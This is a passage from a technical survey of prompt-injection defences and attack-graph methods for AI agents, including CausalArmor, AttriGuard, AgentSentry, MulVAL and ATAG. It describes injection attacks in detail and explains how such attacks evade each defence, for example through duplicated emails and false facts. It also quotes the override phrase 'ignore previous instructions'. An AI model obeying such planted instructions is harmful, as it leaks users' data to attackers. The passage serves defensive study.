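Several defences run a test of this kind while the agent is working. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, start from the idea that the user's request should be the main reason for a privileged action, such as sending a message or changing a file. When the agent proposes one, CausalArmor leaves out each part of the context in turn and measures

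$$\Delta_X(a) = \log P(a \mid C) - \log P(a \mid C \setminus X)$$

This compares the same two probabilities as before, but as a ratio. CausalArmor divides the result by the length of the proposed action, so that long tool calls don't get larger scores. It then flags an outside text $S$ if

$$\bar\Delta_S > \bar\Delta_U - \tau$$

where $U$ is the user's request, the bars mark the length-adjusted scores, and $\tau$ sets how cautious the defence is. At the default, $\tau = 0$, it flags any text that supports the action more than the user's request does.

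A language model then rewrites the flagged text to remove instructions. CausalArmor also blanks out the agent's reasoning after that text, since the agent may have already adopted the attacker's goal. It then asks the agent to choose again. When the reasoning was not blanked out, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. In a harder test, where the attacker could follow the conversation and rewrite a shop's database, CausalArmor reduced the success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73.6% to 71.0%.

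Reading a model's probabilities directly avoids repeated runs, but commercial providers usually don't reveal them. CausalArmor therefore uses a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, to estimate how likely the proposed action is. This worked well in the tests, although strictly it measures what influences the smaller model, not the agent's own model. Kim and colleagues advise operators to keep the choice of the smaller model secret, because an attacker could practise attacks on it. That advice fits poorly with Kerckhoffs's principle that a defence should hold up even if attackers know how it works.

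### AttriGuard: weakening the commands

AttriGuard keeps the outside text but makes it less able to direct the agent. A language model turns code-like structures into prose and commands into descriptions, so "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent". A stricter setting also tones down reasons that make an action seem necessary. The agent then chooses its next action again, with its earlier actions unchanged.

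He and colleagues define the "control effect" of the outside text on a tool call $c$ as

$$\mathrm{CE}(c) = \log p(c) - \log p^{(0)}(c)$$

where $p^{(0)}$ is the call's probability when outside text supplies facts but no steering. AttriGuard can't compute either probability through a commercial interface, so it checks whether the call "survives" the rerun. A call to a tool that the rerun didn't use fails. A call with the same tool and the same details passes. If only the details differ, another language model judges whether the call still fits the user's task.

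The agent acts on the original text and uses the weakened version only for the check. When the researchers made it act on the weakened text instead, it completed 61.8% of ordinary tasks, down from 70.6%.

AttriGuard stopped every attack built from four fixed templates on AgentDojo, across four models, but took about three times as long as an undefended agent. Adaptive attackers with 200 attempts per case succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini 2.5 and 9.8% on Llama 3.3. MELON, the earlier defence that reruns an agent with the user's request replaced, failed in 82% of the same cases on Gemini.

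All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to get the agent to visit a certain website. The attacker only had to mention that more information was available there. Visiting the site was a plausible part of the user's task, so the agent still visited it after the rewriting had removed any trace of a command.

### AgentSentry: four versions of the same moment

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a different system from Agent-Sentry, varies both the user's request and the outside text. Each time a tool returns something, AgentSentry can replay the agent's next decision in four ways, combining the real request or a substitute with the original text or a cleaned version. The substitute, called a probe, instructs the agent to check the outside text for attempts to control it, quote any such passages, and name the action they lead to. Cleaning deletes the quoted passages.

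Let $a$ be the action the agent is about to take and $a'$ the action that the probe brings out. Two scores matter most:

$$\begin{aligned}
S^L &= \hat p(a \mid \text{request, original}) - \hat p(a \mid \text{request, cleaned}) \\
S^M &= \hat p(a' \mid \text{probe, original}) - \hat p(a' \mid \text{probe, cleaned})
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of replays that produce the action. AgentSentry raises an alarm if both scores are positive. It can also raise one when the scores shift over three successive tool results, or when the agent proposes an action that an earlier probe linked to planted text.

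In one recorded run, the first score distinguished an action that depended on a planted instruction from earlier actions that did not. A user asked for a lunch appointment, and a calendar entry contained an instruction to read the user's unread email and forward it to an attacker. The probe detected the instruction at once, so $S^M = 1$ throughout. The agent first looked up a contact and then created the appointment. It still proposed both actions when AgentSentry deleted the instruction, so $S^L = 0$ for those steps. At the third step, the agent proposed to read the unread email. It no longer proposed this when AgentSentry deleted the instruction, so $S^L$ rose to 1.

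After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned text. In one set of tests, it completed the user's task while avoiding the attack in 92.3% of cases, compared with 55.4% when AgentSentry stopped the work after an alarm.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the two rival defences on the same 949 attack cases and 97 harmless tasks, with three models.

| Defence | What it changes in the test | Average attack success rate | Harmless tasks interrupted |
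|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor | Removes one text at a time | 12.0–13.0% | 45–66% |
| AttriGuard | Weakens all outside text | 1.5–7.3% | 21–26% |
| AgentSentry | Replaces the request, cleans the text, or both | 0% | 2–5% |

The ranges cover the three models. Each group found that its own defence did best, so the gaps between the rows may partly reflect how well each group configured the other defences. He and colleagues left out 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases, mainly because the user in those cases had left the decision to the outside text.

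AgentSentry used only one replay per version, so every $\hat p$ in these tests is 0 or 1. Zero successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.39%, but that calculation doesn't allow for variation between runs. Of 96 attacks in longer tasks, where planted text took effect much later or came from several sources, AgentSentry let through 11, CausalArmor 37, and AttriGuard 71.

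In a separate test, 19 attacks designed to evade AgentSentry worked on an undefended agent, and two of them also got past the defence. Both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. AgentSentry can find text that an action depends on, but it doesn't check whether that text is true.

### Tracing the cause inside a model

With an open model, researchers can also change the numbers it computes while it reads. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) investigated where in this process a model distinguishes an instruction from data, and where that distinction affects its behavior.

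Researchers compared prompts such as "Execute this request: Calculate 24 plus 76" and "Summarize this note: Calculate 24 plus 76", where the same text is either a request to execute or a note to summarize. A simple classifier could tell these two roles apart from the model's internal numbers, even when the researchers reversed the link between role and quotation marks. It scored 0.92 on both Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.5 for chance.

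The researchers then took 100 pairs of requests, one needing a weather tool and the other a calculator. While Qwen processed one request, they replaced the component of its internal state along the direction that separates instructions from data with the same component from the other request. Up to layer 16, this never changed the tool the model chose. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82–98% of cases, while replacing everything except that component changed it in only 4–7%. The classifier could already identify the role from earlier layers, where replacing the component had almost no effect.

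So finding information inside a model doesn't show that the information drives its decision at that point. The experiment shows that the model's choice of tool is sensitive to an artificial change along this direction, but it doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction to choose.

In a separate test on AgentDojo, Yu and colleagues estimated a direction from runs in which attacks had succeeded or failed, and edited Qwen's state along it. Editing just before the action reduced the attack success rate from 84.4% to 31.3%, while the same edit at a random token left it at 83.3%. The effects also transferred poorly between attack sources. A direction learned from tool outputs reduced the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but barely affected attacks through Slack messages or stored memory. For the office assistant, a successful test on email would therefore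 be poor evidence about the partner's documents or the assistant's own notes.

### A cause can be harmless

Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number. The agent looks up the number with a banking tool and makes the transfer. If an engineer removed the tool's result, the agent couldn't make the transfer, so the result is a cause of the action. But the user chose Alice as the recipient, and the tool only supplied her account number.

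In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) use this example to ask whether defences based on influence can tell authorized actions from unauthorized ones. Among 29 privileged decisions in harmless benchmark tasks, the user's request had more influence than outside text in 75% of cases where the user gave the necessary value, but in only 17% of cases where the agent had to look it up.

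These tasks also differed in other ways, so the researchers built 24 matched cases covering bank transfers, emails, calendar invitations and adding people to Slack. In one version of each case, the user supplied a needed value, such as Alice's account number. In the other, a legitimate tool supplied the same value. The permission, the action and its intended effect were identical in both versions.

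The researchers reconstructed CausalArmor's score because its code wasn't available, and computed it with Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. The score compares support from the user with support from outside text, and a lower score suggests an attack more strongly. Moving the value from the user to the tool lowered the score in all 24 cases with both models, by an average of 1.18 points with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. At CausalArmor's default setting, this harmless change switched the result from approval to an alarm in 20 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma.

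The researchers then changed the recipient from Alice to Mallory, whom the user hadn't authorized. This lowered the average score by a further 0.53 points with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma. On average, the violation lowered the score only about half as much as the harmless change of source had.

Adjusting the alarm threshold helped only a little. At settings that produced no false alarms in the test, the Llama score caught 12 of 48 unauthorized actions and the Gemma score caught 18.

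Ahad and colleagues also tested AgentWatcher, which applies written rules to the texts that most influenced an action. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 21 of 24 unauthorized actions and only 4 of 24 authorized ones. When the outside text contained a conflicting instruction, it flagged every action, authorized or not, including transfers that still went to Alice.

AttriGuard blocked 113 of 240 authorized actions (47.1%) and 87 of 240 matched unauthorized ones (36.3%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference in block rates (unauthorized minus authorized) runs from −36.3 to +14.6 percentage points. It includes zero, so the test doesn't show that AttriGuard blocks either kind more often. The interval is wide because the 480 checks come from only 24 cases.

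The survival check helps explain this result. AttriGuard automatically approves a call if the rerun proposes exactly the same one, which happened for 138 of the unauthorized calls and 70 of the authorized ones. Fewer unauthorized calls than authorized ones reached the judging model. Among the calls that reached it, AttriGuard blocked 85% of the unauthorized ones and 66% of the authorized ones.

In the transfer to Alice, the edge from the banking tool to the payment is harmless, while the edge from a malicious email to a payment to Mallory is harmful. Both edges are causal because removing the source would change the action, so the test can't distinguish between them. Doing so requires a separate check of source authorization, which is whether the source had the authority to decide that part of the action.

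An analyst should still keep the harmless edge in the graph, because it is harmless only while an attacker can't write to the node it starts from. If an attacker could change the account number in the bank's records, the same lookup and payment would send the money to the attacker.

### The case for keeping the signal

Defenders can reply that a signal can be useful without settling whether an action was authorized, and the audit's own results support this. The unauthorized action looked more like an attack than the authorized one in 17 of 24 cases with Llama and 23 of 24 with Gemma. When agents carried out 14 complete tasks with a conflicting instruction in the outside text, AttriGuard reduced the rate of the unauthorized outcome from 24.3% to 2.9%. However, that instruction was fixed, and an attacker who adapts to the defense might do better.

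He and colleagues had already acknowledged that their method works less well when users delegate more. If a user says "Complete the to-do list in this file", anyone who can edit the file can add a task. They argue that the test attributes such an action correctly, since the user asked for it, but can't show whether the list is genuine. This answer is fair for the to-do list but weaker for Alice's account number, because the user delegated only a detail there and He and colleagues say their method should handle partial delegation.

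They also suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it. For the office assistant, a false alarm would then delay an employee by a few seconds rather than stop the work. But employees who see many false alarms may start approving everything, so the error rate still matters.

### When two texts each suffice

Suppose the outsider sends the same malicious email twice. Either copy alone would make the assistant send the customer file 90% of the time, both together have the same effect, and without them it would never send the file. Removing the first copy changes nothing because the second remains, and removing the second changes nothing because of the first:

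$$\begin{aligned}
\delta_{X_1}(a) &= 0.9 - 0.9 = 0 \\
\delta_{X_2}(a) &= 0.9 - 0.9 = 0 \\
\delta_{\{X_1, X_2\}}(a) &= 0.9 - 0 = 0.9
\end{aligned}$$

Removing one text at a time would show no effect from either email, although together they fully account for the leak. An attacker could therefore defeat CausalArmor by sending one more email. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some effects appear only when several texts change together. They argue that attackers will find it hard to spread influence across several texts, because an instruction in natural language tends to concentrate it in one place. That applies to an instruction split into fragments, but an attacker can repeat a complete instruction instead of splitting it.

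The tester can remove texts in groups. With twenty emails, testing all 190 pairs is manageable, but there are over a million groups of all sizes. Kim and colleagues suggest approximating Shapley values, which average a text's contribution over the different orders in which the texts could be added. In the example, whichever copy is added first contributes 0.9 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets 0.45.

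AttriGuard avoids much of the problem because it weakens all outside text at once. It could block the leak but wouldn't identify which email was responsible, and a company that then deleted only one copy would still be exposed. AgentSentry can delete several passages together, but Zhang and colleagues note that malicious content may remain elsewhere in the agent's state.

The opposite problem arises in the renewal example, where the attack needs both the partner's document and the outsider's email. Removing either text stops the attack, so each appears to account for the whole effect, and the two effects add up to more than the probability of the leak. Testing the texts separately and together distinguishes this case from the duplicate emails and shows whether the graph needs an AND or an OR.

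### When the agent recovers

A test can also miss an effect if it checks only the end of a run. Suppose a planted email makes the assistant send a client's record to the outsider. The assistant then notices that the address doesn't match its file and sends the record again, this time to the client. The client receives the record with or without the planted email, so a test that checks only whether the client received it would find no effect, even though the email caused the outsider to receive it too.

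Ahad and colleagues measured how often a run still succeeds at the end despite a change of this kind. They took 26 privileged decisions from recorded runs, froze each run just before the decision, and had three models choose the next action again. They carried out the new action, then replayed the rest of the original run. In 23 of the 78 combinations of model and decision, the run still passed the benchmark's final check in most repeats, even though the action or its immediate effect had changed. In 22 of those 23, the model had used the intended tool, so a test that compared only tool names would have missed the change too.

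The effect of a block also depends on whether the agent recovers from it. In the complete tasks with a conflicting instruction, AttriGuard blocked 13 proposals for the unauthorized action, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user had authorized. It also blocked nine authorized proposals, and none of those runs ended with the outcome the user wanted.

In the tested version of AttriGuard, some blocks caused the software to skip its check on the next group of tool calls. As a result, 18 of 168 privileged calls ran without that check, and two of them produced the unauthorized outcome. An engineer who stopped the test at the block would have recorded both runs as successful defenses.

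## Deriving attack graphs from logical rules

An analyst can draw the office assistant's graph by hand, but a company with dozens of agents would have to redraw many arrows whenever somebody granted a permission or connected a new tool. A program can instead derive the graph from a description of the system and a set of rules about what attackers can do.

### Facts, rules and MulVAL

One widely used program of this kind is MulVAL, which Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel presented in *MulVAL* (2005) as a tool for analysing computer networks. Its users write the input in Datalog, a simple logical language with facts and rules. For example, the fact `hacl(webServer, fileServer, rpc, 100005)` means that the network lets the web server contact the file server through a certain service. A rule tells the program what follows from the facts:

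```
netAccess(P, H2, Protocol, Port) :-
  execCode(P, H1, Priv),
  hacl(H1, H2, Protocol, Port).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma between conditions means "and". Names that begin with a capital letter are variables. The rule means that if someone (P) can run code on one machine (H1), and the network lets that machine contact another (H2), then P can contact H2. This rule is a Horn clause, which means it has one conclusion and no negated conditions. Two rules with the same conclusion work as an "or".

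The program looks for every rule whose conditions all hold, adds the conclusions to its list of facts, and repeats this until nothing new appears. Ou and colleagues give an example with three kinds of machine:

1. The web server has a known flaw and is reachable from the internet, so the attacker can run code on it.
2. By the rule above, the attacker can now contact the file server.
3. The file server has a flaw too, so the attacker takes it over.
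4. The attacker can now change the programs stored there, which the staff's workstations load.
5. An innocent user runs one of these programs, which gives the attacker the workstation and the confidential project plan on it.

The program assembled this path itself from general rules and separate facts about the machines. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) explains that the program can also output a trace of every rule it used. This trace is the attack graph, with arrows running from each rule's conditions to its conclusion.

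The process has to stop because it can derive only a finite number of facts. If there are $p$ kinds of statement, each involving at most $k$ names, and $n$ names in the system, there are at most $p \cdot n^k$ facts. In 2005, MulVAL analysed a simulated network of 2,000 machines in 15.8 seconds.

Ou and colleagues also ran MulVAL on a real network with seven hundred users, where the workstations had four known flaws. Only one of them let an outsider reach confidential files. Exploiting the other three required an account on the machine, and the organization trusted everyone who had one. The administrators fixed the dangerous flaw and avoided the restarts that patching the others would have required.

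### Extending the rules to agents

*ATAG* adapts MulVAL to applications in which several AI agents work together. It keeps some of MulVAL's names but gives them new meanings.

| Fact | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `inputAgent`, `outputAgent` | The agent receives the user's request, or delivers the final result |
| `execCode` | The agent has a certain tool |
| `hacl` | One agent passes data directly to another |
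| `dataFlow` | One agent's data reaches another indirectly, for instance through shared storage |
| `externalInteraction` | The agent exchanges data with an outside service, such as a website or mail server |
| `llmEngine` | The agent runs on a certain language model |
| `vulExists` | That model is susceptible to a certain attack |
| `missingGuardrail` | The agent lacks a certain protection, such as input sanitization |

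Network analysts can look up software flaws in public databases. ATAG reports finding no equivalent for language models and introduces one. It has 44 records covering 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the researchers' own attacks. Each record names an attack, the model version it worked on, the kind of tool involved and, where known, the success rate. In one record, a single malicious file in a document collection made a small Llama 3 model misbehave 64% of the time.

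### A false itinerary

The researchers tested ATAG on a trip planner with three agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. One works out the destination and the traveller's interests, another researches the city online, and the last writes the itinerary.

In the attack, a user asks for a five-day cultural trip to Palermo, and the attacker adds a sentence to the request telling the system to favour a certain travel blog. The research agent visits the blog, where invisible text praises a bar as one of the best in Palermo. The coordinates given for the bar are about 1,000 km north of the city. The last agent then puts the attacker's location in the itinerary.

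ATAG derives this attack with three rules:

| Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The destination agent is vulnerable to prompt injection | It receives the user's request, its model is susceptible to injected links, and it lacks input sanitization |
| The research agent is vulnerable to "excessive agency", meaning that it can be led beyond its job | The destination agent is vulnerable to prompt injection and passes data to it, its model is susceptible to malicious outside content, and it uses the internet |
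| The itinerary agent is vulnerable to misinformation | The research agent is vulnerable to excessive agency and passes data to it, its model is susceptible to crafted content, and it delivers the final result |

None of the conditions includes an attacker. The rules treat any agent that receives the user's request as exposed, so the graph doesn't show how someone else's sentence got into that request. An analyst would have to add that step to turn the graph into a causal threat graph that starts from something the attacker controls.

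The facts as printed in the paper wouldn't produce the graph, because the research agent appears as `travelResearch` in some places and `travelRsrch` in others, and Datalog treats these as two different agents. The name was probably shortened to fit the page, but a spelling mistake in a company's own facts could remove a path in the same way, without any error message.

### A leak by email

ATAG's other test case is closer to the office assistant. A user tells the application, "Handle today's emails." A coordinating agent delegates the work to agents that fetch the messages, sort them into categories, rank them by urgency, and write and send replies.

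The attacker first sends an email that threatens the sorting agent with termination and tells it to include its standing instructions in its output. The reply agent sends those instructions back to the attacker, revealing how the application works. The attacker then sends another email, disguised as an urgent work task, that asks for a search of recent messages marked "Sensitive" or "Confidential". The application replies with those messages' subjects, senders and opening words.

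The derived graph starts with a prompt injection into the coordinating agent. It continues through the fetching and sorting agents to two leaks by the reply agent, which reveals the standing instructions in one and the user's data in the other.

This graph could mislead a defender. The malicious text arrives from the mail server through the fetching agent, and the coordinating agent receives only the user's innocent request. But every later step in the graph depends on the coordinating agent lacking input sanitization. If the company sanitized users' requests, the whole graph would disappear, even though the malicious email would still get in.

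The rule for leaking data also requires that the application can leak its standing instructions. This matches the demonstration, but an attacker who already knew or guessed how the application worked could skip the first email. If a company only stopped its agents from revealing their instructions, the graph would no longer show the data leak, but the company would still be exposed to it.

### Do the derived paths match real attacks?

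ATAG reports that its program captured every attack demonstrated in the paper. But the rules were written with these attacks in mind, so this result is unsurprising. The paper doesn't measure how many other attacks the graphs missed, or how many derived paths would fail in practice. The case studies show that Datalog can describe attacks on agents, which is useful, but not that ATAG can predict them.

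Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, gave MulVAL the output of a vulnerability scanner and a description of eight fictitious organizations with 199 machines. Two teams of security specialists then spent two days attacking the machines. The teams broke into 29% of the machines that MulVAL had classed as impossible to compromise, more than three times the rate for those it had classed as possible to compromise.

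Sommestad and Sandström attribute the errors mainly to the scanner and to how MulVAL interpreted information about flaws. They see little reason to doubt the logical inferences. For agents, this suggests checking the facts and rules before worrying about the program that combines them.

### Three rules for the office assistant

A few rules are enough to derive the office assistant's leak:

```
controls(X, Agent) :-
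  canWrite(X, Source), reads(Agent, Source).

canWrite(X, Store) :-
  controls(X, Agent), writes(Agent, Store).

leaked(Data, X) :-
  controls(X, Agent), reads(Agent, Data),
  secret(Data), canEmail(Agent, X).
```

Under these rules, anyone who can write something an agent reads can control the agent. Anyone who controls an agent can write wherever it writes, and secret data leaks to them if the agent can read the data and email it to them. The first of these rules is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes that the model obeys whatever it reads.

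The company's facts are:

```
canWrite(outsider, inbox).       canWrite(partner, index).
reads(assistant, inbox).         reads(assistant, index).
reads(assistant, notes).         reads(assistant, customerFile).
writes(assistant, notes).        secret(customerFile).
canEmail(assistant, outsider).   canEmail(assistant, partner).
```

Here `canEmail` means that no check outside the model would stop the assistant from sending secret data to that recipient. The program then works in rounds:

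1. The outsider can write to the inbox and the partner to the index, and the assistant reads both. The program derives `controls(outsider, assistant)` and `controls(partner, assistant)`.
2. Each of them can now write to the assistant's notes, and the customer file can leak to each of them. This adds four more facts.
3. The assistant reads its own notes, so anyone who can write to them controls the assistant. The program already has those facts, so it stops.

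If the company installs a reliable check on outgoing mail, the analyst deletes the two `canEmail` facts and reruns the program. Both leaks disappear, but the outsider and the partner can still write to the notes, which the company needs to address separately.

### Missing rules and imperfect guardrails

An attack graph includes a path only if someone has written the rules for it. The three rules above cover only email, so they would miss a leak through an image link like the one in Copilot. The original MulVAL similarly had no rules for software flaws whose main effect is to expose or alter data, and it could analyze only 84% of the flaws then listed for Red Hat Linux.

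ATAG's rules also need a matching record in its database. If a company moves its agents to a model that isn't in the database, the program has no `vulExists` facts for it and derives no attacks. The empty graph would mean only that nobody has recorded an attack on that model.

ATAG also treats input sanitization as either absent or fully effective. Its injection rules apply only when sanitization is missing, so an analyst who declares it present removes the injection and everything that depends on it, even if the sanitizer catches only nine malicious emails out of ten. This is hard to justify because adaptive attackers got past most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

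MulVAL, by Ou and colleagues, lets the user add hypothetical flaws to test whether a network would stay secure if someone discovered a new one. The program tries each possible flaw, or each pair, and looks for violations of the security policy. Trying every pair among 20 kinds of software on 1,000 machines took 273 seconds.

An analyst could do the same with guardrails by adding a rule to ATAG:

```
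missingGuardrail(Agent, G) :-
  assumedBroken(Agent, G).
```

The program would then run once for each guardrail, assuming each time that this one had failed. If a leak appeared in one of these runs, the company would know that only that guardrail was preventing it.

### What if the attacker loses ground?

MulVAL never withdraws a fact it has derived. This reflects an assumption called monotonicity, which Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik (2002) made explicit in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*. Under this assumption, no successful step by the attacker makes another impossible, so the attacker never has to backtrack. Monotonicity also rules out negated conditions, such as "the administrator has not noticed".

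The assumption greatly reduces computation. Ammann and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that tracked the state of a whole system, with five machines and eight kinds of attack. That analysis took two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. Ammann and colleagues' method needs at most 229 nodes for the same problem, one for each fact that can be true or false.

Monotonicity also lets the program avoid loops. In the office assistant's third round, control of the notes leads back to control of the assistant, which the attacker already has, so the program can leave out that arrow. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) notes that this is why logical attack graphs are acyclic.

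Ammann and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as attacks that crash the service they exploit or use up a network connection that the attacker may need again. They argue that a skilled attacker can usually work around such losses, for example by restarting the service. They don't model attackers who get caught. *URSID* (2023) also assumes monotonicity and accepts that this may exclude destructive attacks and unstable exploits, arguing that these are a small proportion of attacks in practice. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis*, however, argues that methods based on monotonicity cannot represent real-world situations.

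With AI agents, the exceptions are common. Prompt injection is an unstable exploit because the same text may work on one run and fail on the next. An attacker can also lose control of the office assistant. In a long session, the software may shorten the context and drop the planted instruction before the assistant opens the customer file. An employee may delete the strange email after the assistant mentions it, or the session may end.

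Some defences remove permissions while the assistant is working. Suppose the company's software withdraws access to the customer file as soon as the assistant reads an outsider's email, and restores it only for a new task with a fresh context. The outsider can influence the assistant, and the assistant can read the file, but never during the same task. MulVAL would still derive the leak, because it treats both facts as permanently true.

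Ignoring an attacker's losses may add false paths to the graph, but it won't hide true ones that the rules describe, because an attacker who never loses anything can do everything a real attacker can. However, the graph won't show the benefit of a good defence that takes away something the attacker has gained, so the company might choose a worse defence whose benefit it does show. An analyst can avoid this by attaching a time step to each fact, so that "can read the file" may hold at step 1 and not at step 2, but the model then becomes larger and takes more work to write.

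### Attack graphs drawn by language models

Writing rules takes expertise, so researchers have begun using language models to write them. In *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence Reports*, Hou, Hu and colleagues (2026) generate rules from written accounts of real attacks. They explain that asking a model to do this in one go is unreliable because it merges some steps and splits others, leaves out conditions that the report only implies, and describes the same condition in different words. For example, a rule that produces "attacker has password" won't connect to one that requires "credentials stolen".

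The system first uses a model to list the steps of the attack, then to add what each step requires and produces. It translates these into a fixed vocabulary, looks for requirements that no earlier step satisfies, and tries to repair the gaps. A program could derive the attacker's goal from the resulting rules in 19 of 20 reports. This shows that the rules can be chained together, but not that each one is correct. The reports also described attacks that had already taken place.

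Models do less well when they have to work out an attack themselves. *GARAGE* (Pi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the design of a vehicle and asked them for an attack graph. The test covered four known attacks, on a Jeep, a Mercedes, a Nissan and a BMW, over 320 runs. The researchers hid the vehicle's name and removed the attack being tested from the models' reference material.

One of the eight models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, also acted as the judge. It scored every graph, including its own, out of 100 for feasibility, giving no credit for any step after the first one that wouldn't work. The proprietary models averaged 59.0 and the open-weight ones 39.2. About 77% of the graphs contained at least one invented element, such as a software flaw or protocol. Access to the reference material made no real difference; the average score was 46.6 with it and 47.8 without it. The attacks were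 public, so the models may have remembered parts of them.

The graphs were least accurate in the middle. Nearly all of them had an at least partly correct way into the vehicle and final effect, such as control of the brakes, but only 15% had an at least partly correct step where the attacker runs code inside the vehicle. That step often depends on details of one manufacturer's software. The comparable steps in an AI agent might be easier to find, because a company can list its agents' tools and permissions. But *GARAGE* tested only vehicles, and the models it used all came out in 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to how well current models would draw a graph for the office assistant.

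*Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (Stevanovic and Wachter, 2026) combines the two approaches. Language models help write the MulVAL rules in advance, security scanners supply the facts, and MulVAL derives the paths. In tests on 54 exercises in breaking into web applications, MulVAL derived a successful break-in for every one, typically in under half a minute including the scans.

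However, in 24 of the 54 exercises, the derived paths included none of the flaws needed for the intended solution. On average, 83.9% of the paths in an exercise were unrelated to those flaws, although some might have been genuine alternatives. Stevanovic and Wachter inspected the relevant rules by hand but did not measure how many were correct. Checking whether a graph reaches the attacker's goal is therefore a weak test, because a few overly permissive rules can connect almost any starting point to that goal.

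A wrong rule is easier to correct than a missing one. If a language model suggests a rule that the office assistant could leak records through calendar invitations, an engineer can test the attack and delete the rule if it fails. If the model doesn't suggest the rule and the analyst doesn't think of it, nothing in the graph will prompt anyone to test the attack.

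## Distance, likelihood and risk scores on a graph

A company with a threat graph for its office assistant may want to calculate a score from it, to compare two designs or decide which path to block first. The simplest score is the number of steps between an attacker and a harmful action. Other scores estimate how likely the attacker is to complete those steps.

### Privilege-escalation distance

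Dehghantanha and Homayoun define the privilege-escalation distance (PED) of a causal threat graph $G = (V, E)$ as

$$\text{PED} = \min_{u \in U,\ \pi \in \Pi} \text{dist}_G(u, \pi)$$

where $U \subseteq V$ contains the untrusted inputs, $\Pi \subseteq V$ contains the privileged actions, and $\text{dist}_G$ is the number of edges on the shortest directed path. They read a higher distance as a sign of more barriers.

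In the office assistant's graph, the untrusted inputs are MAIL and DOC, and the privileged action is SENT. FILE is not an untrusted input because the attacker doesn't control it.

- MAIL → CONTEXT → CALL → BROKER → SENT has 4 edges.
- DOC → INDEX → CONTEXT → CALL → BROKER → SENT has 5 edges.

The distance is therefore 4.

Suppose the company adds a filter that rejects any email containing the phrase "ignore previous instructions". The analyst draws it as a new node between MAIL and CONTEXT, and the distance rises to 5, but the company is hardly any safer because an attacker only has to rephrase the email. A perfect filter would remove the path from MAIL, but the distance would also be 5 because the path from DOC would remain.

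The result also depends on how finely the analyst draws the graph. Merging CALL and BROKER into one node lowers the distance to 3 without any change to the software. Some edges are hardly barriers, such as the one from BROKER to SENT, which is the mail program's normal operation.

The distance also doesn't account for AND conditions. If the company removed the assistant's access to the customer file, the leak would be impossible, but MAIL would still be four edges from SENT. Because the formula uses only the shortest path, the company could connect ten more public mailboxes without changing the result.

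The measure is more useful for detecting shortcuts. Suppose a developer gives the assistant a web request tool that bypasses the check on outgoing mail. The new path MAIL → CONTEXT → CALL → WEB has three edges, so the distance falls from 4 to 3. A program that recalculates the distance after every change could alert the security team.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun give every edge a weight of 1 by default but allow other weights. One natural choice is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the attacker gets across the edge. Adding these weights along a path is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path is the one most likely to succeed. A filter that passes 95% of attacks adds 0.05 to the distance, while one that passes 5% adds 3.0. This fixes the problem with the weak filter, but it requires someone to supply the probabilities.

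### Multiplying along a path

*ATAG*, the program that derives attack graphs for groups of agents, takes its probabilities from published attack success rates. Its score for a step that the attacker can reach is roughly

$$r(\text{step}) = \max_{\text{rules}} \Big( r_{\text{rule}} \times \prod_i r(\text{condition}_i) \Big)$$

Each rule has its own score, $r_{\text{rule}}$. A condition's score is the success rate in ATAG's database if the condition is a known weakness in a model, or the score the program has already calculated if it is an earlier step in the attack. The program multiplies the scores of conditions that must hold together, takes the highest score where several rules lead to the same step, and then sorts the paths by risk.

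Suppose the route through the stranger's email and the route through the partner's document each have a 0.3 chance of leaking the customer file. Taking the highest gives 0.3. If the routes are independent, however, the chance that at least one of them works is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^2 = 0.51$$

The maximum is a reasonable way to identify the worst path, but it understates the chance of a leak. It also stays at 0.3 when the company closes one of two equally dangerous paths, even though a leak is then less likely.

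Multiplication can go wrong in the opposite direction when steps share a cause. In ATAG's email case, an attacker has to get past the coordinating, fetching and sorting agents with a trick called "context ignoring". Let $c$ be the trick's success rate, and suppose every other score is 1. Three independent steps would give $c^3$. But the rule for the final data leak depends on several earlier steps that also depend on one another, so multiplying through all of them counts the same injections repeatedly and gives $c^7$. With $c = 0.8$, the score is 0.21 instead of 0.51.

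ATAG also scores each agent by multiplying its success rate by its potential impact, estimated from the number of connections the agent has to other agents. That number roughly indicates how far an attack might spread, but it is a poor measure of what the company would lose. For example, a scheduling agent connected to ten others could score higher than the only agent that can open the customer file.

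### Bayesian attack graphs

A Bayesian attack graph treats each node as an event that may or may not happen and gives the event's probability for every combination of outcomes at the nodes leading into it. Because a step shared by several attack paths appears only once in the graph, the calculation doesn't count it twice.

In the office assistant's graph, the email and the document take different routes into CONTEXT but share everything after it. Suppose each has a 0.6 chance of getting a malicious instruction into the context. Once an instruction is there, the records leave the company half the time, and a second instruction doesn't help. Each route on its own still has a $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ chance of success. Together they give

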